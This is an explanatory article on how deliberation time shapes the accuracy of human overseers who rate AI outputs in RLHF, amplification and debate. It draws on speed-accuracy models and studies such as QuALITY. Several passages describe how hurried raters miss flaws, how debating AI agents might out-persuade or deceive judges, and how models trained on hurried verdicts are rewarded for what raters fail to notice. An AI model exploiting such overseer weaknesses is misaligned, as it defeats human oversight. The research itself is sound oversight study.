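# How human judgment quality depends on deliberation time, and what this means for short-horizon overseers

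## What is a short-horizon overseer, and why rely on one?

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, people called overseers evaluate what an AI system writes or does, and developers use their evaluations to train, correct or block the system. A short-horizon overseer spends seconds to minutes on each judgment and carries little or nothing over to the next. For example, a rater might have five minutes to read a question and two long answers from an AI model and say which answer is better. Little of what she learns from one pair helps her with the next. Developers then train the model on thousands of judgments like hers.

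A short-horizon overseer has to answer quickly, while a colleague with a free afternoon could look up the sources, redo the arithmetic and call a specialist. They differ in deliberation time, the time a person has, or takes, to think about one question before answering. Several proposals for supervising AI systems assume that enough quick judgments, suitably combined, can replace slow ones. Whether they can depends on what people lose by judging quickly, and on whether those losses cancel out or add up when the judgments are combined.

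Five minutes is a realistic figure. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took about seven minutes on average to choose between two long responses to a deliberately difficult query. The 21 evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took just under a minute per rating. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* cites Bloomberg reporting that raters of Bard, an early Google chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes for a task.

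### From verdicts to a trained model

The usual route runs through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) states the standard link between those numbers and a rater's choice:

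P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two answers have equal scores, the rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A one-point lead raises the chance that she prefers the higher-scoring answer to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that best explain the choices people made. The rater influences the language model only through the reward model, which grades far more answers than she will ever read. If she regularly mistakes length for quality, training will reward length.

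In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the method to deep neural networks, using raters who were quicker than any of those above. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, such as a simulated robot's movement, and then compared pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. Each comparison took them three to five seconds on average. To allow for slips, the fitting procedure assumed a 10% chance that a rater had answered at random. This is a sensible way to treat careless clicks, but it doesn't correct for correlated errors, the mistakes that many raters tend to make together, because the reward model fits those as if they were real preferences.

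RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes rewarding models for answers a program can check. AI models also supply some of the preference judgments. Outsiders don't know how large that share is for the newest models, though Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Many people are still involved. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI had thousands of contractors helping to improve its models in September 2026, and that several had lost their jobs for handing the work to an AI.

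### HCH, amplification and debate

A comparison of two answers is useful only if the rater can tell which is better. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* already warned in the GPT-4 era that as models improve, their mistakes become subtler and harder for its trainers to spot. Some tasks, such as designing a transit system or securing a large computer network, are too big for any one person to judge, however much time they have. Three related proposals try to extend human judgment to such tasks by giving each person only a small piece.

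The most abstract is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in 2016. In HCH, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. If Hugh were choosing where to buy a house, one copy could look at safety in a single neighbourhood and another could look at prices there. A third copy would assess the neighbourhood from their reports, and Hugh would compare neighbourhoods. Every step uses human judgment, and each judgment can be small. A small judgment can still take time, and in an earlier sketch of the idea Christiano gave the person a few days per question. Short deliberation times become relevant when one asks how small the pieces can get.

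The hope is that a large tree of people who each think briefly can do as well as one person thinking for a very long time. If everyone asks three subquestions and the tree runs ten levels below the top, it holds 88,573 people, and at ten minutes each they put in over seven working years. Christiano wrote that if all goes well, one can think of the result as a person thinking for a long time, but that we do not know whether all will go well. He added that it is not clear what it would mean for a human to think for ten thousand years. Others who find the idea useful would be satisfied if a large team of non-experts could match an expert, whether or not the team's reasoning resembled one person's long reflection.

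The hope depends on two uncertain assumptions, that people given enough time could answer a very broad range of questions, and that questions can be split into parts easier than the whole. In a podcast by Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, Christiano treated both as matters to investigate through experiments with people. The second assumption is close to factored cognition, the hypothesis that many people, each doing a small part with little context, can do hard thinking together. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the parts as subtasks that a person can solve "in a manageable time".

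Nobody can build an endless regress of Hughs, but iterated amplification, described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), is a way to approximate one. A person takes a question and asks the current AI model a subquestion that would help, and the model answers it. After a fixed number of these exchanges, the person writes a final answer, and the model is trained to produce that answer on its own. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gives a compact version in which a human answers questions with access to a model, the model learns to imitate the human and model together, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. At first the model's answers are useless and the person does everything. Later the model can answer simple questions, so the person can answer slightly harder ones by breaking them up,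 and the model learns to answer those too.

The human therefore has two small tasks, choosing the subquestions and combining the replies, and a second model learns to predict how the human does both so that the person need not be present every time. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the training loop on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. It worked almost as quickly as training on the true answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, where ordinary training needed tens of millions of answers. But a hand-written program split the questions, so, as they acknowledge, the result doesn't show whether humans can decompose real tasks.

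*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI agents see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. At the end, a human judge reads the exchange and picks as winner the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each agent for winning. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

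If that holds, a small check can settle a large question. Suppose the agents disagree about how many prime numbers there are below a million. The first agent gives a total for the whole range and a count for its lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the second agent points to that half. They divide again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree only about whether one number is prime. The judge checks that number and a few additions. With everyday questions, though, each new argument may reverse the judge's opinion. Suppose one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The judge may think Bali is obviously right until the first agent mentions that her passport won't arrive in time, and then think Alaska is obviously right until the second mentions the two-week express service. A judge who stopped early could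 feel sure and be wrong. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also questioned whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

### The case for brief judgments

The obvious reason to rely on short-horizon overseers is that they can judge many more cases in the same amount of time. Ought, a research organisation that studied how to scale up human deliberation, used the example of Mitt Romney's claim to have cut the government of Massachusetts while governor in its project *Predicting Slow Judgments*. Anyone can guess whether the claim is true, but a confident judgment requires research and could take five hours. In the time it takes to produce that one label, a rater who needs a minute per verdict could give three hundred, and one who needs seven minutes could give more than forty. Ought's approach was to collect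 many quick judgments and a few slow ones, and to train a model to predict the slow ones from both.

A judging format that takes longer does not always produce better labels. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators assessed work whose quality the researchers had set in advance. They took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two pieces directly and 4.73 minutes to score pieces against a rubric, a checklist of criteria. The comparisons recovered the true order far better, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.15 for the rubric scores. Because the two formats involved different tasks, this is not evidence that judging faster improves accuracy, but it does show that a developer can sometimes save time by changing what annotators are asked to do.

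Another reason to rely on short-horizon overseers is that training requires so many judgments. A reinforcement learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues called it "prohibitively expensive" to have people grade all of it. Their learned reward model let people give feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, but that still took several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task. Using short clips made this practical. Earlier work had people compare whole runs, and the experiments gathered roughly a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times the human time. Debate has the same problem. Irving and colleagues expected a model to predict most verdicts because human time is expensive, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) measures the human work in training by how often the judging procedure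 has to consult a person.

Each round of training also requires new judgments, because preference data works best when it is about outputs from the current model or a closely related one. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches and says a small one costs about $500,000. On that schedule, annotators can't spend an afternoon on each comparison.

A third argument is that a person who sees less of a persuasive or corrupting output may be less influenced by it, though whether seeing less protects a judge or makes her easier to fool is an open empirical question.

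### Four meanings of "little time"

The evidence on quick judgment comes from studies that restricted different things, and the word "fast" hides the difference. A newspaper case helps to pull them apart. A rater of Google's AI had 30 minutes per task, and then her employer cut the timer to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words. She began to doubt the quality of her own work, according to a Guardian report that the blog post *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces. (Google's reply, as quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, was that such ratings help it measure its systems and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".)

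The 15 minutes are the time available, which someone else sets. Time pressure is the stress a person feels about the clock. Short limits often come with time pressure, but one rater may work calmly under a 15-minute limit while another, who is paid per item, feels rushed with no limit at all. An experiment that shortens a deadline may both reduce the time available and increase time pressure, so a drop in accuracy could come from less thinking or from stress.

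Time taken is what a log records when people may stop whenever they like, so it is partly their own choice. The *PERSONAJUDGE* figure measures time taken, from the start of an item to the final rating, excluding idle pauses of more than 30 seconds. Such logs are poor evidence of how much extra time helps, because people take longer on hard items. Their slow answers can therefore be less accurate than their quick ones even if every extra minute helped. A cleaner test compares the same person's fast and slow judgments on the same question.

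A context limit restricts what the judge may see, no matter how long she thinks. Amplification uses one when the question is about a hundred-page design document and the person looks only at small parts of it. The first debate experiment tested only a context limit. Its judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When two opposing agents chose which pixels to reveal, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The experiment had no time pressure and no human judge, so the result is not evidence about how a five-minute limit affects human judgment.

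"Short horizon" refers to how long the human spends judging, not how far ahead the AI plans. A rater can spend five minutes on an AI system's ten-year plan for a power grid, and an auditor can spend a month on a system that only picks the next move in a game.

### Measuring a judge

Suppose a rater checks 20 claims from an AI's answer, 10 true and 10 false, and says each time she is 90% sure.

| | She says "true" | She says "false" |
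|---|---|---|
| 10 true claims | 9 | 1 |
| 10 false claims | 5 | 5 |

Her accuracy, the share of her verdicts that are right, is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Her discrimination is her ability to tell true claims from false ones, apart from any general tendency to favor one answer. The simplest measure of it is the percentage of true claims she calls true (90%) minus the percentage of false claims she calls true (50%), which is 40 points. Her response bias is her tendency to favor one answer. She said "true" 14 times when only 10 claims were true. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. She claimed 90% confidence and got 70% right, so she is overconfident.

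Raters can match on one of these measures and differ on another. A second rater who accepts 7 of the true claims and 3 of the false ones also scores 70% with a gap of 40 points, but doesn't lean either way. A third who calls everything true scores 50% here and would score 90% on a set with 18 true claims in 20, despite being unable to tell true from false at all. When raters choose between two answers, they may lean towards the longer one or the one with the better opening, both known biases in preference data.

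Some faults in a rater's verdicts are easier to correct than others. A developer who knows the first rater's habits can give less weight to her "true", which is right 9 times in 14, and more to her "false", which is right 5 times in 6. The developer can also lower the rater's stated confidence to 70%. But none of these adjustments can improve how well she distinguished true claims from false ones when she answered.

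## How does accuracy grow as a person thinks longer?

Extra time before answering can help a rater tell items apart more accurately. Psychologists describe this improvement with a speed-accuracy curve, which plots accuracy against the time a person has before answering. The curve typically starts with a delay in which the person can only guess. Accuracy then rises steeply and eventually levels off.

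Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the idea to a 1911 experiment in which Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found that accuracy varied in an orderly way with the time they took. Those people chose their own times, but later experimenters controlled when people answered. In the response-signal method, people must answer as soon as they get a signal, such as a tone, which comes after an unpredictable interval. Comparing accuracy across intervals gives the whole curve of accuracy against time.

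Salinas, Scerra and colleagues (2014), in *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task*, report an unusually clear example from two monkeys. Each monkey had to look at whichever of two dots matched a given colour, and had to start preparing the eye movement before the dots changed from yellow to their final colours. Accuracy rose from about 50% with very little viewing time to nearly 100% with enough. It reached 75% after 134 milliseconds of viewing for one monkey and 157 for the other. The rise from 62.5% to 87.5% took only 24 and 40 milliseconds respectively, so a few extra milliseconds improved accuracy greatly in the middle of the curve but hardly at all at either end.

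### The standard formula

To keep response bias out of the curve, researchers often plot d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of discrimination, instead of the percentage correct. For a rater who checks claims,

d′ = z(share of true claims she calls true) − z(share of false claims she calls true)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 90% becomes 1.28. The rater who accepted 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones has a d′ of 1.28. Someone who accepts false claims as often as true ones has a d′ of zero. If a rater has no response bias and sees equal numbers of true and false claims, the share she gets right is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the normal cumulative probability, the reverse of z.

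Ivanoff, Blagdon and colleagues (2014), in *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer*, give the usual equation for the curve and credit it to Wickelgren. With plain letters for its symbols, it is

d′(t) = L(1 − exp(−b(t − d))) for t > d, and d′(t) = 0 before that

- t is the time since the person first saw the question.
- d, without the prime, is the delay before she can do better than guess.
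- L is the ceiling, the highest d′ she would reach with unlimited time.
- b is the rate at which she closes the gap to the ceiling once the delay is over.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a rater has L = 2, b = 0.5 per minute and d = 1 minute.

| Minutes allowed | d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.79 | 65% |
| 3 | 1.26 | 74% |
| 5 | 1.73 | 81% |
| 10 | 1.98 | 84% |
| No limit | 2.00 | 84% |

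Her second minute of thinking adds 15 percentage points to her accuracy, and her third adds 8. Going from five minutes to ten adds only 3. After the delay, each minute closes about 39% of the remaining gap between her d′ and its ceiling. d′ always reaches about 63% of its ceiling at time 1/b + d, which is three minutes here. Papers such as *The structure-sensitivity of memory access* use that time as a single measure of speed.

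Two raters who differ in accuracy at a short deadline may not differ at a longer one. In an experiment that Heitz describes, he and Engle gave people between 200 and 700 milliseconds to identify a letter surrounded by distracting letters. People with high and low working memory capacity both started at chance and seemed to reach the same maximum accuracy, but those with low capacity improved more slowly as they got more time. A test at a single intermediate deadline would have made the low-capacity group look less capable. Similarly, a developer who ranks raters by their three-minute judgments may partly be ranking them by speed.

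### How evidence accumulates

The exponential formula describes the shape of the curve but doesn't explain it. The leading explanation is that people accumulate evidence until they have enough, or until time runs out. Its best-known version in psychology is the diffusion model, which goes back to *A Theory of Memory Retrieval* (Ratcliff, 1978).

In this model, a person choosing between two answers keeps a running total of the evidence, x. The total starts at zero, where neither answer is ahead. Each moment adds a small piece of evidence that moves the total towards one answer or the other. The pieces support the right answer on average, but they are noisy, so any one of them may support the wrong answer. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, write each small step as

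dx = A dt + c dW

Here A, called the drift, is the average amount of evidence for the right answer that arrives per unit of time. It is large for easy questions and small for hard ones. The second term is random noise of strength c, which is equally likely to push the total in either direction.

Suppose a timer stops the person at time T and she picks whichever answer is ahead. By then the drift has moved the total by AT on average, while the noise has spread it out by c√T. The ratio between them, which determines how often the right answer is ahead, grows with the square root of time:

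P(correct) = Φ((A/c)√T)

If A/c is 0.5, a person is right 69% of the time after one unit of time, 84% after four and 93% after nine. They need four times as long to double their d′.

If there is no timer, she has to decide for herself when to stop. In the model she stops as soon as the total reaches a threshold, +k for the right answer or −k for the wrong one. (She doesn't know which is which, so the thresholds are the same distance from zero.) The threshold then determines both how often she is wrong and how long she takes on average:

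P(error) = 1 / (1 + exp(2Ak/c²))

average time = (k/A) × tanh(Ak/c²)

With A = 0.5 and c = 1, these formulas give the following results. The last column shows how accurate she would be if a timer stopped her at her average time on every question.

| Threshold k | Average time | Accuracy | Accuracy with a timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 73% | 68% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 88% | 81% |
| 3 | 5.4 | 95% | 88% |

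A person who sets a higher threshold for evidence answers more slowly and more accurately, because a run of misleading evidence is less likely to push the total to the wrong side. She also does better than she would by stopping after a fixed time, because she stops early when the evidence is clear and spends longer when it is balanced. Srivastava and Leonard (2014) explain in *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks* that this stopping rule corresponds to a statistical test that needs the fewest observations, on average, for a given error rate. That result assumes that the person wants to be accurate and sets her threshold accordingly. Heitz reports that people tend to answer faster and less accurately when the next question follows quickly, because hurrying then earns them more rewards. A rater who earns a fixed fee per item has a similar incentive to hurry.

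Demands for speed usually lower the threshold, but Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016) note in *Diffusion Decision Model* that extreme demands can also lower the drift. The person then gets less evidence from each moment of thought.

Average accuracy could also rise with time simply because people mix blind guesses with fully considered answers, and guess less often when they have longer. Accuracy of 70% could then mean that people knew the answer to 40% of the questions and guessed between two answers on the rest. Heitz describes several tests of this idea. The idea fitted results from an easy colour task. But when Swensson gave people a harder comparison of rectangles and set aside the likely guesses, accuracy still varied with response time. Reed then used response signals to prevent early guessing, and accuracy still rose with time. People therefore do some guessing under tight deadlines,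 but this doesn't explain the whole curve.

### Why there is a ceiling

In the diffusion model with a timer, accuracy approaches 100% as thinking time increases. Each new piece of evidence supports the right answer on average, and its noise is unrelated to the noise in earlier pieces, so the noise averages out. In the exponential formula, accuracy cannot rise above a ceiling set by L.

People's results fall somewhere in between. In *Temporal Integration of Auditory Information Is Invariant to Temporal Grouping Cues*, five listeners judged sequences of tone bursts. Their accuracy on the clearest sequences passed 99% in less than a second, while their accuracy on less clear ones kept rising with longer listening. In *Non-monotonic Temporal-Weighting Indicates a Dynamically Modulated Evidence-Integration Mechanism*, people compared the flickering brightness of disks and were right 72.9% of the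 time after one second, 76.7% after two and 79.6% after three. This is slower improvement than under the square-root rule, which would give about 81% after two seconds and 85% after three, starting from the same 72.9%.

The diffusion model gains a ceiling if the drift varies between questions, as Ratcliff assumed in 1978. Suppose the drift has an average of m and a standard deviation of s across questions. Accuracy at time T is then

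P(correct) = Φ(mT / √(c²T + s²T²))

As T grows, accuracy approaches Φ(m/s), because the noise within each question averages out but the differences between questions remain. If m equals s, the ceiling is 84%, as in the worked example. On the other 16% of questions, the drift is negative, meaning that the evidence available to the person supports the wrong answer on balance. More time makes her more likely to get them wrong.

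Researchers disagree about how much of the real pattern this assumption explains. It also accounts for a common finding on difficult tasks, that wrong answers take longer than right ones, because questions with weak evidence produce answers that are both slow and often wrong. Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth (2026), in *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability*, tested it on memory data from 132 people. They tried to replace the assumed random variation in drift with measured differences, such as how common a word was and people's brain activity on each trial. These measurements explained a good deal of the variation in drift, but the model still needed almost as much random variation as before. Sun and colleagues concluded that something else was producing the slow errors in those data.

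Forgetting could also limit accuracy. Bogacz and colleagues analyse a variant of the model in which old evidence fades as new evidence arrives. The total eventually hovers around a fixed level, and more time stops improving accuracy. A rater who reads a long report without taking notes may reach this point by the last chapter.

For an overseer, the most important limits on accuracy are probably missing knowledge and a wrong framing of the question. Suppose an AI system recommends the correct adult dose of a medicine for a child. A rater who has overlooked the patient's age can recheck the arithmetic for hours and still approve the answer. If she doesn't know that the medicine interacts with another one the child takes, she won't find out by rereading. She might find out by looking it up, but then she has new evidence as well as more time, and the new evidence raises the highest accuracy she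 can reach.

The exponential formula also leaves out cases in which a quick answer is less accurate than a guess. Ratcliff and colleagues give the example of judging whether "a bird is a robin" is true. People who must answer very early mostly call it true, because the two words are strongly associated, but with a little more time they mostly call it false. If a set of questions includes many such statements, accuracy can dip below 50% before it rises.

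### The start-up cost

In the diffusion model, the delay at the beginning of the curve is mainly the time needed to take in the question and make the response. In laboratory tasks this is a fraction of a second. A rater comparing two long answers may need minutes to read them, recall the instructions and work out what the user wanted. Every new judge has to spend this time again, and so does the same judge when she moves to a new case and carries nothing over.

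In the worked example, one rater with ten minutes has nine left after the one-minute start-up delay. Five raters with two minutes each have five minutes left between them. Ten raters with one minute each have none, and all of them are guessing. Whether a group's extra verdicts make up for the lost time depends on how their errors combine and how a developer divides the budget. In the earlier tree of 88,573 people with ten minutes each, a one-minute delay would take up a tenth of the total working time, and a five-minute delay would take up half.

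Splitting a task into pieces can reduce the time spent learning the background when each piece requires less background than the whole. Checking whether one number is prime requires almost none. But judging whether one paragraph of a contract is fair may require reading most of the contract, in which case five people judging one paragraph each would all have to read most of it.

### Time pressure across many studies

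Szalma, Hancock and Quinn (2008), in *A Meta-Analysis Of The Effect Of Time Pressure On Human Performance*, combined 827 effect sizes from 125 references and found that time pressure had a small harmful effect on performance overall. That average mixes speed with accuracy, so gains in one can offset losses in the other. On both perceptual and cognitive tasks, time pressure made people faster but less accurate, so the small average effect should not reassure anyone who relies on hurried raters. In the few studies of motor tasks, time pressure slowed people down, and the results for accuracy were inconclusive.

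The effects also varied widely between studies, which suggests that other features of the task matter. Results differed even within *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task*, which reports two experiments where people learned to predict an outcome from a cue. In four comparisons, time pressure improved performance once, worsened it once and made no difference twice. Performance improved because hurried people predicted the more likely outcome more often, which was the better strategy.

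Szalma and colleagues' result supports the general expectation that hurried judgments are less accurate. But a developer can't use it to work out how much accuracy a rater loses when her time limit drops from 30 minutes to 15. That requires a curve of accuracy against time for the task in question.

### From seconds to minutes and hours

Almost all the precise curves of accuracy over time come from very short tasks. Ratcliff and colleagues present the diffusion model as an account of choices made within a second or two, which they contrast with decisions that involve prolonged deliberation, such as which candidate to vote for. Researchers have sometimes applied the model to longer tasks. *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* mentions one that took several seconds per trial, which is still much less than the seven minutes an annotator may spend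 comparing two long responses.

The basic logic of accumulating evidence is the same at any timescale. In a 1958 experiment that Heitz describes, Becker had people draw cards marked with letters until they could tell which of several mixtures the cards came from. They gathered evidence deliberately, one card at a time, and their behaviour roughly matched the statistical theory behind the diffusion model. A rater who checks the citations in an AI system's answer one by one gathers evidence in a similar way.

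Longer tasks depend more on memory. Ratcliff and colleagues review experiments in which people combine a sequence of separate items into one decision. People gave more weight to later items in some experiments and to earlier items in others. The few studies that examined the full distribution of decision times found far more variation than in single-glance tasks, and the simple model could not reproduce it. The order of the arguments might therefore affect how a judge decides a long debate between two AI systems, and the basic curve does not account for this.

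People also change their methods when they have longer. In a few seconds, a rater can only go on her first impression. In ten minutes she can redo a calculation, and in an hour she can find out that the question rests on a mistake. Each method may take some time to start helping and may stop helping after a point, so accuracy could stay flat for a while and then rise again. Encyclopedia.pub summarises a meta-analysis of Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which people complete abstract patterns. According to the meta-analysis, a time limit substantially changes how scores correlate with other abilities. The timed and untimed versions seem to measure partly different things, so a curve fitted to the accuracy of quick answers may not predict the accuracy of slow ones well.

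Average accuracy can rise smoothly even when each person's accuracy jumps suddenly. Suppose every rater guesses until she notices the one decisive flaw in an answer, and that in each minute after an initial delay, a fixed share of those still guessing notice it. Average accuracy would follow an exponential curve, although each rater jumped from 50% to 100% in an instant. The choice of formula can also make it hard to see a ceiling on accuracy. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* used time limits from 0.7 to 4.2 seconds and fitted an equation in which accuracy must eventually reach 100%. That assumption may be reasonable for counting dots, but accuracy on an overseer's questions often levels off below 100%.

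To justify using the curve for judgments that take minutes or hours, researchers would have to measure it over those times. They could randomly assign time limits to questions of the same kind, including a limit long enough to show where accuracy levels off. Heitz notes that three deadlines are mathematically enough to fit the curve, though many experiments use five to eight. A stricter test would be to fit the curve to judgments made in, say, two, five and fifteen minutes, predict the accuracy of one-hour judgments, and then collect those judgments to check the prediction.

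## How much do extra minutes add on demanding questions?

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, had hundreds of volunteers answer the same questions first quickly and then slowly. The volunteers became more accurate with more time, but by less than expected. Researchers using other tasks have found accuracy gaps of 20 or even 40 percentage points between quick and slow answers. The size of the gap seems to depend largely on whether people can use the time to look for new information or only to think about what they already know.

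### The same people at three speeds

Evans and colleagues set two tasks. In Fermi comparisons, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms or whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. They were not allowed to look anything up. In the other task, people judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true, and they could search the web. The study used the verdicts of professional fact-checkers at PolitiFact as the right answers.

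For each Fermi comparison, people had 15 seconds to make a fast judgment, then 60 more to revise it, then another 180. The slow judgment therefore took at most 4 minutes and 15 seconds. For political statements, the stages lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds, or up to eight minutes in all. People could finish early, so a "slow" judgment on a very easy or very hard question might take half a minute or less.

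The volunteers came through social media and wanted to get better at judging probabilities. On Fermi comparisons, 619 people gave 18,577 judgments about 2,379 questions. On political statements, 594 people gave 7,974 judgments about 1,769 statements. Each judgment was a probability p that the statement was true, with a penalty of

(p − y)², where y = 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false

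Someone who says a statement is 80% likely to be true gets a penalty of 0.04 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false. Someone who says 50% every time gets a penalty of 0.25.

Slow judgments had lower penalties than fast ones on average. Many people started at 50% and moved towards 0% or 100% as they thought, while those who were confident after a few seconds were less likely to change their minds. Evans and colleagues called the improvement significant but smaller than they had hoped. The procedure may have reduced the improvement, because people who did nothing in the later stages kept their first answer.

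Evans and colleagues also warned that the dataset was unlikely to be a good test for predicting slow judgments. Many questions were so easy that people answered with 95–100% confidence, and many others were so hard that they stayed at 50–55%. Extra minutes make little difference to either kind. People also avoid extra work when it is unlikely to help, so they recommended tasks where each bit of extra effort improves the answer slightly. Half the volunteers answered five questions or fewer in each task, which made differences in skill hard to tell from luck. On Fermi comparisons, the best two-thirds of people might all have been equally good.

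### Predicting the slow answers

Evans and colleagues then tested how well machine-learning models could predict the slow judgments. The errors below are the average squared differences between the probability a model predicted and the one the person gave, so a model could do well by predicting people's mistakes.

| Prediction for each slow judgment | Fermi comparisons | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
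| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best model, most training data | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best model, few slow judgments in training | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |

The 0.098 came from a simple statistical model that pooled everyone's judgments on each question. It didn't use information about who had answered or what the question was about, so it couldn't predict anything about a question nobody had answered. More complex models, designed to learn about individual people, did worse. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the models of 2018 to learn to identify hard questions from their wording.

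In the study in the third row, Evans and colleagues hid the slow judgment from the training data in 97% of the cases where a person had answered a question, and in most of those they hid the medium one too. On Fermi comparisons, the best model kept about two-thirds of its advantage over always predicting 50%. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to replace slow labels with fast ones. But it is little evidence of how well a person's quick answer predicts her own slow answer, because the researchers usually removed that quick answer as well.

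The bottom row also shows how accurate the slow judgments were. If a model predicts that everyone will give the true answer with certainty, its error on each judgment equals that person's own penalty. The average penalty was 0.216 on Fermi comparisons and 0.242 on political statements, hardly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Much of this comes from confident mistakes, which squared error weights heavily. The top and bottom rows together imply that people gave the right answer an average probability of 67% on Fermi comparisons and 65% on political statements. Even with up to eight minutes and a search engine, their judgments were still far from the fact-checkers'.

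### Forty-five seconds with a long text

The gap between hurried and unhurried readers is much larger in *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test for language models that researchers have since used in experiments on AI debate. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers, about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A pool of 45 annotators answered the questions under two conditions.

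Readers in the hurried condition could take as long as they liked to read the question and the options. They then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and 5 more seconds to answer after it disappeared. They got 48.2% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. For about half the questions in the final dataset, most of the five hurried readers chose a wrong answer. They were evidently trying, because they got 83.8% right on check questions that a quick keyword search could often settle.

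In the unhurried condition, annotators read a whole text, answered all 20 questions about it, and answered three more about the quality of each question. This took them 50 to 60 minutes, or about three minutes per question including the reading. Individual readers agreed with the accepted answer 91.2% of the time. Pang and colleagues usually cite 93.5% as human accuracy, but that is the majority vote of three new readers on a sample of 367 questions. Comparing individuals is fairer, and gives a gap of 43 points between hurried and unhurried readers. This comparison still slightly favors the unhurried readers, because their own votes helped decide which answers counted as right.

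Part of the gap comes from how Pang and colleagues collected the questions. They paid writers a bonus of $1.20 for each question that unhurried readers found clear and answered as the writer intended, but that most hurried readers got wrong. After each round they told the writers how their questions had done. They also threw out questions that most unhurried readers found ambiguous. The 43-point gap therefore shows how much hurry can lower accuracy when someone selects questions to exploit it, and the effect on ordinary reading questions is probably smaller. The selected questions still matter for oversight, because developers who train an AI system on hurried verdicts also reward it for whatever hurried readers fail to notice.

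Hurried readers recovered some of the lost accuracy with practice. Their accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, even though the writers were getting feedback on how to defeat them over the same period. Pang and colleagues thought the readers had probably found better ways to search the text. A test of new raters under a tight time limit may therefore overstate how much the limit lowers experienced raters' accuracy.

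### Searching the medical literature

In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) studied 85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and 8 nurses. Everyone first answered 16 clinical questions from their own knowledge, taking 34 seconds on average. One question was whether nicotine replacement is appropriate for a patient who had a heart attack two days ago. Participants then answered the same questions with a search engine covering about 730,000 medical articles. The researchers randomly varied the search limit between three, six and nine minutes, and each person worked under all three.

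| Time pressure, as participants rated it | Answers | Right before searching | Right after searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 580 | 31% | 41% |
| Medium | 475 | 35% | 55% |
| Low | 598 | 36% | 65% |
| All | 1,653 | 34% | 54% |

Van der Vegt and colleagues asked participants after each question to rate whether they had had enough time, and the rows group answers by that rating, not by the limit of three, six or nine minutes. Someone who finds the right article in two minutes will probably say she had plenty of time, whatever the limit was. The low-pressure group may therefore contain more of the easy questions and lucky searches, so the 24-point difference between 41% and 65% probably overstates what a longer limit would achieve.

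The overall rise from 34% to 54% doesn't have this problem, since it compares the same people on the same questions, but it combines the benefit of using a search engine with that of a second look. Searching also sometimes led people to replace a right answer with a wrong one, more often when they felt rushed. A rater who has to stop halfway through a search may have found a misleading article but not the one that corrects it.

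### Time to search and time to think

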